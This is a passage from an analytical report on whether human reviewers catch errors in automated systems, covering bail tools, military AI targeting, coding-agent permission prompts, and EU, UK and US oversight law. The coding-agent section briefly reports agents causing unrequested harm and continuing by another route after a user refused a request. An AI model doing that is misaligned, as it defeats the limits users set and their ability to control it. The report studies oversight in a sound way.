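In Dane County the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, which seems to contradict the findings about the mid-Atlantic judges. The algorithms and places differed, but part of the explanation may be that the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same number of people, so they measured only which was better at choosing whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the PSA's actual recommendations, which were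 harsher. In the cases where the judge did not see its output, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36 percent of people and the judge imposed it on 25 percent. If most arrestees stay out of trouble, a harsher rule will lead to needless bail more often, even if it ranks people well. The problem could then be the threshold the PSA's designers chose, which is much easier to fix than a poor ranking.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite imbalance in a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges were much harsher than the PSA. In 46 percent of the cases where judges saw the PSA, it recommended release but they demanded cash bail. Including the cases where they were more lenient, judges departed from the recommendation about 52 percent of the time. Without the PSA, their decisions differed from it about 58 percent of the time, so the PSA again had only a small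 effect, reducing disagreement by about six percentage points.

The Utah data also show how easily one could mistake these departures for correct decisions. Among people the PSA recommended releasing, 14.8 percent of those on whom judges imposed cash bail were later arrested for a new offence, compared with 11.8 percent of those released without it. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw comparisons cannot show how often the judges were right. The judges may have noticed something the score missed, but bail can itself change what happens to a person, for instance if he loses his job while in jail.

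Both trials focus more on whether the machine helps the judge than on whether the judge catches its errors. Wider evidence on whether the machine helps is similar. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A reviewer who mostly relies on her own judgment may be unlikely to suffer from automation bias, but she also gets little benefit from a good machine.

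### When overrides depend on pressure

A change to a risk tool used by US immigration officers came close to testing whether they would resist its recommendations. The tool recommended either detaining or releasing people until June 2017, when it stopped recommending release. The people being assessed had presumably not all become more dangerous, so officers who judged each case independently should have overridden the tool far more often. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

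This is better evidence of deference than a low override rate alone, because the recommendations changed much more than the cases probably did. It still doesn't show that officers trusted the tool, because they may have taken the change as an order from above. The supervisors' behaviour suggests it was one. If so, the officers lacked power over the outcome, and training them to be more sceptical of software would not have helped.

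Pressure can also affect judges. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from a decision. For example, a judge who releases a defendant on the tool's advice may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

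Elections can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often brought little benefit.

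A low override rate can also be a good sign. Research on hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited in Angelova and colleagues' bail study, found that managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse employees.

### Doctors who depart from guidelines

Doctors face much the same choice when a general guideline does not seem to suit a patient. Although a guideline is not an AI system, they too must decide when to make an exception. The bail study cites mixed evidence on how well they do this. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment could not justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Many physicians' choices were no better than random.

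Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have strong reason to choose well for their families, so the difference may reflect expert knowledge that the guidelines leave out. It could also reflect overconfidence, since adherence alone does not show whether the patients did better.

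The atrial fibrillation study provides more evidence on unnecessary exceptions than on missed ones. To measure both kinds of mistake in doctors who review a machine's output, a hospital could mix cases with known answers into their work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. It would also have to test the doctors periodically without the machine to detect a loss of skill, because an accurate machine can keep a doctor's results good while her own skill declines.

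### AI-generated targets in the Iran war

Outsiders usually know much less about how review works in war. The United States began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data from many sources, to identify important targets and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that a human always made the final decision on what to strike and when. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds.

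Cooper was describing a procedure, so his statement isn't evidence of how well people carried it out. The best-reported facts are about speed. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Harding gives a total of 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days. Accounts differ on whether AI suggested hundreds of the first day's targets or about a thousand.

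Nobody can calculate the review time per target from these numbers without knowing how many people were reviewing and when they started. Frank Whitworth, a US official, said before the war that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 83 people working without a break. An army could find that many people, so the pace alone doesn't prove that review was a formality. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how the military was using the system. The figures also don't show how many recommendations reviewers rejected or how many they should have rejected.

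The campaign's best-known error happened on its first day, when a missile struck an elementary school in Minab. The strike killed at least 175 people, including scores of young children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Klare reports that US officials told The New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible.

How it happened is less certain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times account of what investigators found. The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people who needed the note never saw it, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information. These are reports about an investigation, and the evidence behind them could be incomplete.

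It has not been established whether AI had any part in choosing the school. US Central Command declined to comment while the investigation continued. Unnamed sources told Semafor that humans were to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but someone had to compare them with older pictures, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for this.

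If these accounts are right, the error was opaque to the final reviewers even though the analyst had recognised it years earlier. A person had made the classification error, which would have misled a careful officer as easily as it misled a machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado similarly lacked information, but had only a minute to decide. The school had stood there for years, so the military had plenty of time to check before the war began.

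A minimum review time would not have solved this problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants American law to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. In five seconds, a reviewer might notice that a target on a screen looks wrong, but could not find an old note in another computer system.

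### Permission requests from coding agents

Software companies have better data because they can record every approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to disagree with it. Most of the commands are probably harmless and should be approved, so the 97 percent figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones users approve.

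Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with approval fatigue.

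Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding them as a second check would have achieved very little. They caught about 5 percent of the checker's misses, compared with 13.6 percent of dangerous commands overall. That comparison rests on only six refusals, but it suggests that the commands the checker missed were also harder for people to catch.

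Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it had an interest in the outcome. The results include hit rates but no false alarm rates for either the testers or the checker. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on a real project might be more careful. But developers may have already clicked through thousands of requests, which could make them less careful than someone in a single session.

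As a rough calculation, suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and 3 percent of harmless ones. For every dangerous command they stopped, they would refuse about 220 harmless ones and let about six other dangerous ones through. That could still be worthwhile if the command they stopped would have deleted a company's customer records, but it would not amount to control over what the agent does.

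Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because an AI model graded the sessions and users chose their own settings, so people who approve commands by hand may be doing different work from people who don't.

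Many users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes data from Anthropic in which new users gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have learned when the agent is likely to go wrong, but the data don't show how many interruptions were needed or came in time.

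People approve so much partly because of fatigue, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also mentions pressure to deliver work. It warns that a tool that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat them as a preference and ask for permission less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave them too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The study covered only reports of problems, so it can't show how often approval works.

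In *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, Neely (2026) recounts that during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, a human reviewer refused a harmful change that an AI agent had proposed to an open-source project.

Refusing a single request may not stop an AI agent, because agents often try another way to finish the task. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the person could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit they had tried to set.

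## What the law asks of human oversight and how it fares against the evidence

Several legal systems now require people to oversee machine decisions or take part in them. The main rules specify what the reviewer must know or be able to do, but none sets a minimum share of errors she must catch.

| Rule | What it requires | What it presumes about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | She can notice faults and resist automation bias if she has suitable tools and warnings |
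| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | With some exceptions, people have a right not to face important decisions made solely by a machine | Her involvement protects the person concerned |
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Extra safeguards apply to important decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Outsiders can tell real involvement from a rubber stamp |
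| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Trained commanders and operators know when to rely on the weapon |

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants, control access to essential services or identify people from a distance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a reviewer must be able to understand such a system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. The reviewer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

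These provisions cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think effective oversight needs. But Article 14 does not specify how much time the reviewer should have, or whether she should have information from outside the system. A caseworker could understand her software well, have full authority to reverse its recommendations, and still miss a doctor's letter that its summary left out. The evidence on malfunctions is also discouraging. Few participants in the heart-sound trial mentioned unprompted that the program had become less reliable.

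Article 14 also requires makers to help reviewers "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on makers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how much time a clerk has for each case. Awareness also may not be enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate a model's output critically, but its errors still appear to have lowered their scores. A warning against trusting the machine could also lead reviewers to reject more of its correct outputs, which would do more harm than good if the machine rarely erred.

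The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker would reject 60 percent of wrong matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve a wrong match only 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). But two people looking at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake. Requiring both to agree catches more errors than a majority vote because one objection is enough, though if each also wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct matches, the pair could reject nearly 10 percent. EU or national lawmakers can drop the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

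Article 15 requires makers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but the Act does not require a similar figure for the people who review its output. Regulators could still ask for one, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a maker whose reviewers miss most errors would struggle to show that. The effect of Article 14 will depend largely on whether regulators ask for this kind of evidence or accept a manual, a training record and a stop button.

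Article 14 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. They did not change the wording of Article 14, but they softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to take measures that support such understanding.

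Official advice on what Article 14 means in practice is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and explain only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. The draft notes that systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply if they were in use before the rules began to apply. A benefits office could therefore run an old system for years before it had to comply with Article 14.

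### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk under the AI Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines. But it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every output.

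European data protection authorities advised that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), these authorities and the UK regulator both warned that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. This is a poor test because a perfect reviewer of a very accurate machine would almost always agree with it.

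The EU's Court of Justice used a better test in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 because the lender made the final decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

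This approach fits the evidence better because it is based on the machine's influence on the outcome, not just on who signs the letter. But that influence is hard to measure. When a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, its staff may be following the score, or they may have reached the same conclusions from the applicants' other records. The Dane County judge, for example, often agreed with the algorithm without seeing its recommendation. Ideally, a court would compare decisions made with and without the score.

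When Article 22 permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person affected can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom will not know about the right or have the means to use it. He also doubts that the human will improve the decision.

One advantage of appeals is that people who have been treated wrongly may be more likely to complain. Suppose a benefits office refuses 10,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and that 30 percent of the people wrongly refused appeal, compared with 3 percent of the others. The reviewer then sees 327 cases, of which about 9 percent are errors. If she catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 5 percent of correct decisions, she breaks even when 7.7 percent of the cases she sees are errors. She would therefore make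 matters slightly better by reviewing only the appeals, but worse by reviewing every refusal. Applicants may also bring a payslip or a letter that the machine never had. Green's objection still holds for the 70 people who were wrongly refused and never appeal.

### The UK's test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also permits more automated decisions, as long as the organisation provides safeguards, such as telling people about the decision and letting them contest it.

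The new wording makes it harder to avoid the safeguards by having a person rubber-stamp decisions, but it doesn't specify how to recognise a rubber stamp. Approval records alone are not enough, since a careful reviewer and a careless one can leave the same record. An inspector could look for signs that review was impossible, such as too little time or no access to the file. This check would expose the worst arrangements, but it would not show whether a reviewer with plenty of time could recognise a wrong prediction.

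An employer may also have to choose between a reviewer who improves accuracy and one who satisfies the law. A manager might encourage overrides to show meaningful human involvement, but overrides can make decisions less accurate, as they did with the mid-Atlantic bail judges.

### Weapons

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that let "commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though it is often described as doing so. A commander can exercise that judgment before the attack, for instance by deciding where and for how long to switch on a weapon that will then choose its own targets. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases or ships against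 attacks too fast for people to handle individually.

In some ways the directive is more realistic than a rule that someone must approve every shot. It requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand, which partly follows Danzig's advice to put more effort into the earlier stages. It also addresses the problem, evident in the Patriot shootdowns, that a crew with a minute to act and only the machine's symbol to go on can give or withhold approval without exercising much judgment.

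The directive's weakness is the word "appropriate". A flexible standard makes sense because a missile defence crew and a drone pilot need different things, but it lets officials conclude that very little judgment is appropriate when the enemy is fast. The directive governs weapons, so it probably has little effect on a program such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve. If the reports about the school in Minab are right, the reviewers lacked an analyst's note from 2019, and even a well-designed weapon would have struck the same building.

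Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN treaty on inhumane conventional weapons, without agreeing on a binding instrument. The current group of experts works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Its mandate was to report to a review conference in November 2026. Drafts from the talks have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves as much open as the American wording does. Green cites an earlier article by Crootof that found the same "inherent imprecision" in the phrase "meaningful human control". Imprecise wording helps governments agree on a text, but they may interpret it differently.

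### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world about human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores used in criminal justice and by the Allegheny County call screeners. The collection shows what governments commonly ask for, although it was not a random sample.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by machines, as the GDPR does. Green finds these restrictions the weakest. In courts and child welfare, where public concern is greatest, a human usually makes the final decision already, so the rules change nothing. Elsewhere, an agency can technically comply by adding someone who approves everything.

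Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. The developer of COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, encourages staff to override it where appropriate, and Allegheny County stresses that its screeners remain free to disagree with its tool. Green replies that people often use this freedom badly. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release people, and were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

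The remaining seven documents ask for "meaningful" human input. None defines it precisely, but Green finds three common elements. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand it, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying too much on the algorithm. He argues that the ability to disagree doesn't ensure good overrides, that explanations and transparency have often failed to help people find errors, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

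Green concludes that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight these policies call for. His criticism of the policies is fair, since they rarely cite evidence that review works, but his claim about reviewers is too broad. He acknowledges that the Allegheny screeners corrected many of a faulty program's scores because they could see records it had misread. He also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for a forecast of who will miss a court date, but not for a benefits calculation that a clerk can check against a payslip. The policies also overgeneralize, by assuming that people can review both.

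### How oversight can legitimise a bad system

Green's second charge is that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have improved or rejected. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of concerns to accompany the scores and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

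Green sees a contradiction here. If scores may not change any sentences, there is no reason to use them, but if they may, the court's worries about their quality remain. This argument is slightly oversimplified, because a judge might reasonably give a score some weight, as she would the testimony of a witness who is often mistaken, and it would then change a few borderline sentences. But she would need to know how much weight the score deserved, and she could not learn that from a list of concerns.

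Oversight also lets an agency defend the same system in two incompatible ways. Green reports that Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that influences what help job seekers receive, then answered criticism by calling it merely a "second opinion". Staff may not be able to correct an algorithm that is better than they are, and if they can correct it easily, its precision is less impressive.

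The examples make it credible that promises of human oversight lead agencies to adopt bad systems, but they do not show how often this happens. To prove it in any one case, we would need to know what the agency would have done without the promise. Some agencies would have bought the system anyway and run it with no human involvement, as Michigan did with MIDAS.

### Institutional oversight in two stages

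Green would move the main check to the time before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify its plan in writing, starting with whether an algorithm should have any role in the decision. He thinks governments should ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, because better accuracy or better reviewers would not make those uses just.

For other uses, Green's answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision needs human discretion. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision follows fixed rules, he would rely mostly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion, he would leave the decision to people. In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless careful research showed that the algorithm helped.

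An agency that wanted to combine the two would then have to test them together. Green suggests starting with laypeople, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then testing professionals in a laboratory. The agency would be justified in using the algorithm on real cases only if the results were good, and it would continue monitoring during that use.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and decide whether to approve the plan. Green models local review on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could follow the American procedure for new regulations by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and explaining how they responded.

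The proposal would replace an assumption about reviewers with evidence, and it would make agency leaders answer for their choice of system. But tests before adoption may poorly predict performance years later, when errors have become rarer and reviewers have lost practice. A software update could also outdate the results within months, and elected councils may not understand the results well.

Another objection is that agencies rarely have to pass such a test before letting people decide alone. If human decisions are bad, delaying a better algorithm also harms people. For example, keeping the algorithm from the mid-Atlantic bail judges until everyone was satisfied could have led to more misconduct, more needless detention, or both. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other reforms. That is true, but the agency would have to carry them out. The fairest test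 would compare the proposed combination of human and algorithm with both the algorithm alone and the existing human practice.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues think the MABA-MABA trap, the assumption that combining people and machines gives the best of both, leads lawmakers to keep adding humans who can't do the job. For example, a lawmaker sees that an algorithm ignores unusual circumstances, recalls that people are good at judging them, and requires a person to approve the algorithm's decisions.

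But people may lose their strengths when they work with a machine, because its output can sway their judgment and their skills can fade. Requiring human approval does not address either problem.

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers regulate the whole system of people and machines. Lawmakers would first state what the human is there to do, then regulate the technology, working conditions and organisation to suit that job. The paper looks to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices for examples, and treats the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The three authors disagree sharply about whether humans or algorithms generally make better decisions, so their agreement on this point does not depend on a shared preference for either.

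### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer may be blamed for failing at a job she could not have done. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France 447, after which attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on a system that had given them little practice at flying by hand.

Green describes a case of this kind in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who used it. The police chief said facial recognition had not failed and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

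At that error rate, most of the matches that even a fairly good reviewer approved would be wrong. Out of 1,000 matches, 960 would be wrong and 40 right. A reviewer who rejected 60 percent of the wrong matches and 5 percent of the right ones would approve 384 wrong matches and 38 right ones, so about nine in ten approved matches would identify an innocent person. The officers could have avoided the arrest by looking for other evidence, and Green agrees that they should have investigated more thoroughly. But the department's leaders chose the system, and they could have forbidden arrests based on a match alone.

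The law can make this problem better or worse. The AI Act places its duties on makers and employers, so an injured person can pursue someone more powerful than the reviewer. A rule that merely requires a human to make the final decision may make the problem worse, because it gives everyone else an easy defence.

### Reasons to keep a human who cannot detect errors

Many people believe that important decisions should involve a human for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, the most familiar being dignity. A woman who may lose custody of her child might reasonably want someone to listen to her, even if a machine would predict the child's safety just as well. This argument can hold even if reviewers miss the machine's errors, because they can still listen, explain and show respect. It does not justify having a clerk approve the file without reading it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues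 call such arrangements "skeuomorphic humanity", because they only look like human decisions.

Human review of a very accurate machine can add more errors than it removes, and a person who would suffer from those errors might prefer to let the machine decide. Someone who defends review on grounds of dignity should be willing to say that dignity is worth the extra errors, or find a way to hear people that does not let a poor reviewer change the result.

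Accountability is another reason to involve a human, since nobody can punish or vote out an algorithm. But the reviewer is the wrong person to hold accountable if she can't detect errors. She can explain an output only by repeating the system's explanation, and punishing her will not improve the next decision. It makes more sense to hold accountable the official who set the caseload, chose the system and can withdraw it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition allows for this.

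The argument from legitimacy is harder to defend. People may accept a court's or an agency's decisions more readily if they know that a human made them. But if they accept those decisions because they wrongly believe the human would have caught a mistake, their trust is misplaced. An agency could tell the public that its reviewer listens to applicants but rarely corrects the software. Some people might still prefer that arrangement, but agencies seldom describe it so frankly.

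Defenders of the law can also argue that a duty of oversight forces companies to build better systems. Even if today's reviewers miss most errors, Article 14 could lead companies to provide better evidence, clearer displays and a working means of reversing a decision. This argument requires that reviewers could do better with a different design, but a clearer display won't show a judge whether a defendant would have reoffended. If no design would let people oversee a system effectively, then on a strict reading Article 14 forbids the system. That would answer Green's charge that oversight policies legitimise bad systems, but only if regulators were willing to enforce the ban.

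Finally, removing the human may be worse. The Allegheny screeners are good evidence for this, and Michigan's fully automated fraud accusations are a warning. Green also rejects simply leaving the decision to the algorithm. But if a reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones and the machine is usually right, her overrides will spoil more decisions than they correct, so accuracy is not a reason to keep her in charge.

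A clerk who must approve each decision might still be useful because she is slow. If faulty software sends out 10,000 false accusations overnight, the harm is done before anyone complains. If the clerk can approve only 100 a day, complaints from the first few hundred people may stop the rest. A daily limit in the software would do the same more cheaply, without giving the false impression that the clerk was checking the accusations.

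A human can also refuse to take part in something openly wrong. A soldier who could not spot a faulty radar track can still recognise an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, and an official may find it harder to abuse a machine if using it requires many people's cooperation. This protection against malevolence is a serious reason to keep people involved, but it does not extend to the errors that worried Danzig, because the soldier would have to recognise that something was wrong before he could refuse.

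## Ways to make review work and safeguards that do not depend on it

Laws on human oversight mostly leave employers to work out how a reviewer will catch errors. An employer can change what the reviewer knows, how long she has, which cases she sees and what happens when she objects. Some errors will still get past her, so the employer also needs safeguards that work whether or not she notices them.

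### Giving the reviewer a better chance

Reviewers regain what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access when they have a source of information independent of the machine, as the Allegheny call screeners did with the county's records. A caseworker, for example, would get the claimant's original letters as well as the machine's summary. However, reading the letters takes up the time that the summary saved.

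Some of this advantage may not last. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which people seemed able to check AI models more capable than themselves. Those people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve. Facts about a particular case, such as what an applicant says by phone, should stay useful longer, because even a much better model lacks them until somebody supplies them.

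Giving each reviewer fewer cases leaves her time to use what she knows and helps her stay attentive, which is part of self-control. In the EU, airport security officers may inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which the hit rate of officers with a heavy workload began to fall after ten minutes, by 2 percent at first and then faster as the shift went on. But the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes how little anyone knows about performance over time, so the limit is largely a precaution.

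Giving reviewers more time also requires more staff. An office with 10,000 cases a day needs about 56 reviewers if each spends two minutes on a case and reviews for six hours a day. At five minutes a case, it needs about 139. The extra three minutes would not help if the output were a prediction that nobody could check even in an hour.

The office could instead send people only the cases where they are likely to improve the result. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct outputs. If she reviews everything, about 67 errors will remain, more than the machine made. Now suppose 200 outputs have low confidence scores from the machine, and these contain 40 of the errors. If she reviews only those, she corrects 24 errors and adds 8, which leaves 34.

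This depends on the machine being less confident when it is wrong. The other 800 outputs, which contain ten errors, get no review, so someone should check a random sample of them. The doubtful cases will also tend to be harder for people to judge. If the reviewer's hit rate on them fell to 40 percent and her false alarm rate rose to 10 percent, she would correct 16 errors and add 16 new ones, leaving the total unchanged.

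AI agents need a different way of choosing what people review, because one task may involve hundreds of actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action and should instead decide at set points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. An agent might read files freely but need a person's approval before deleting a database. Whoever sets these points must know which actions are dangerous, and the request doesn't always make that obvious.

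Practicing without software maintains the skills that reviewers lose when it does most of their work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task unaided. If the software is better than they are, however, unaided work on real cases will produce more errors. A hospital could avoid this by having radiologists read old scans whose diagnoses later tests have confirmed. This would take only the radiologists' time and would also show whether their skills were slipping. How much practice they would need is unclear.

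Some people expect users to adapt to AI as they did to search engines, which might make such exercises unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. That is a good reason to expect the work to be harder, but people may still get better at it.

Protecting reviewers who object gives them both power and a reason to use it. Mitchell and colleagues propose dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and barring people from approving outputs that benefit them. An employer that requires written reasons for overrides could also require them for a sample of approvals, so that agreeing with the machine is no longer an easy way to avoid paperwork.

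Mistaken objections also become easier. A reviewer who often rejects correct outputs would do more damage if nobody questioned her. The employer should therefore check whether her objections were right, while still protecting her from punishment for honest mistakes.

### Seeded errors in practice

A seeded error is a known mistake that an employer places among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. It shows the employer whether the other measures are working, and regular tests may help the reviewer stay attentive, but it gives her no new power or information.

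Suppose a benefits office seeds a clerk's cases with 100 wrong decisions, and she overrides 60 of them. Her estimated hit rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 69 percent. If the office had seeded only 25 errors and she had caught 15, the interval would be about 41 to 77 percent, too wide to be much use. Estimating her hit rate to within five percentage points would take about 370 seeded errors. If seeded errors make up 2 percent of her work, she must review 5,000 cases to see even 100 of them, which takes about six months at 40 cases a day.

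To tell whether the reviewer helps, the office also needs her false alarm rate, which it can measure by including outputs that someone has already confirmed as correct. This takes more cases because small differences in the rate matter. If the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time and she catches 60 percent of its errors, her review helps only when she wrongly flags fewer than about 3.2 percent of correct outputs.

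If she rejects 5 out of 100 correct outputs, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent, so she could be on either side of that line. If she rejects 50 out of 1,000, her true rate is probably between 3.8 and 6.5 percent, and her review is probably adding errors. Rechecking every ordinary case in which she overrode the machine takes less work. If she handled 5,000 cases and 250 of her overrides were wrong, her false alarm rate is about 5 percent, since nearly all of the 5,000 outputs were correct.

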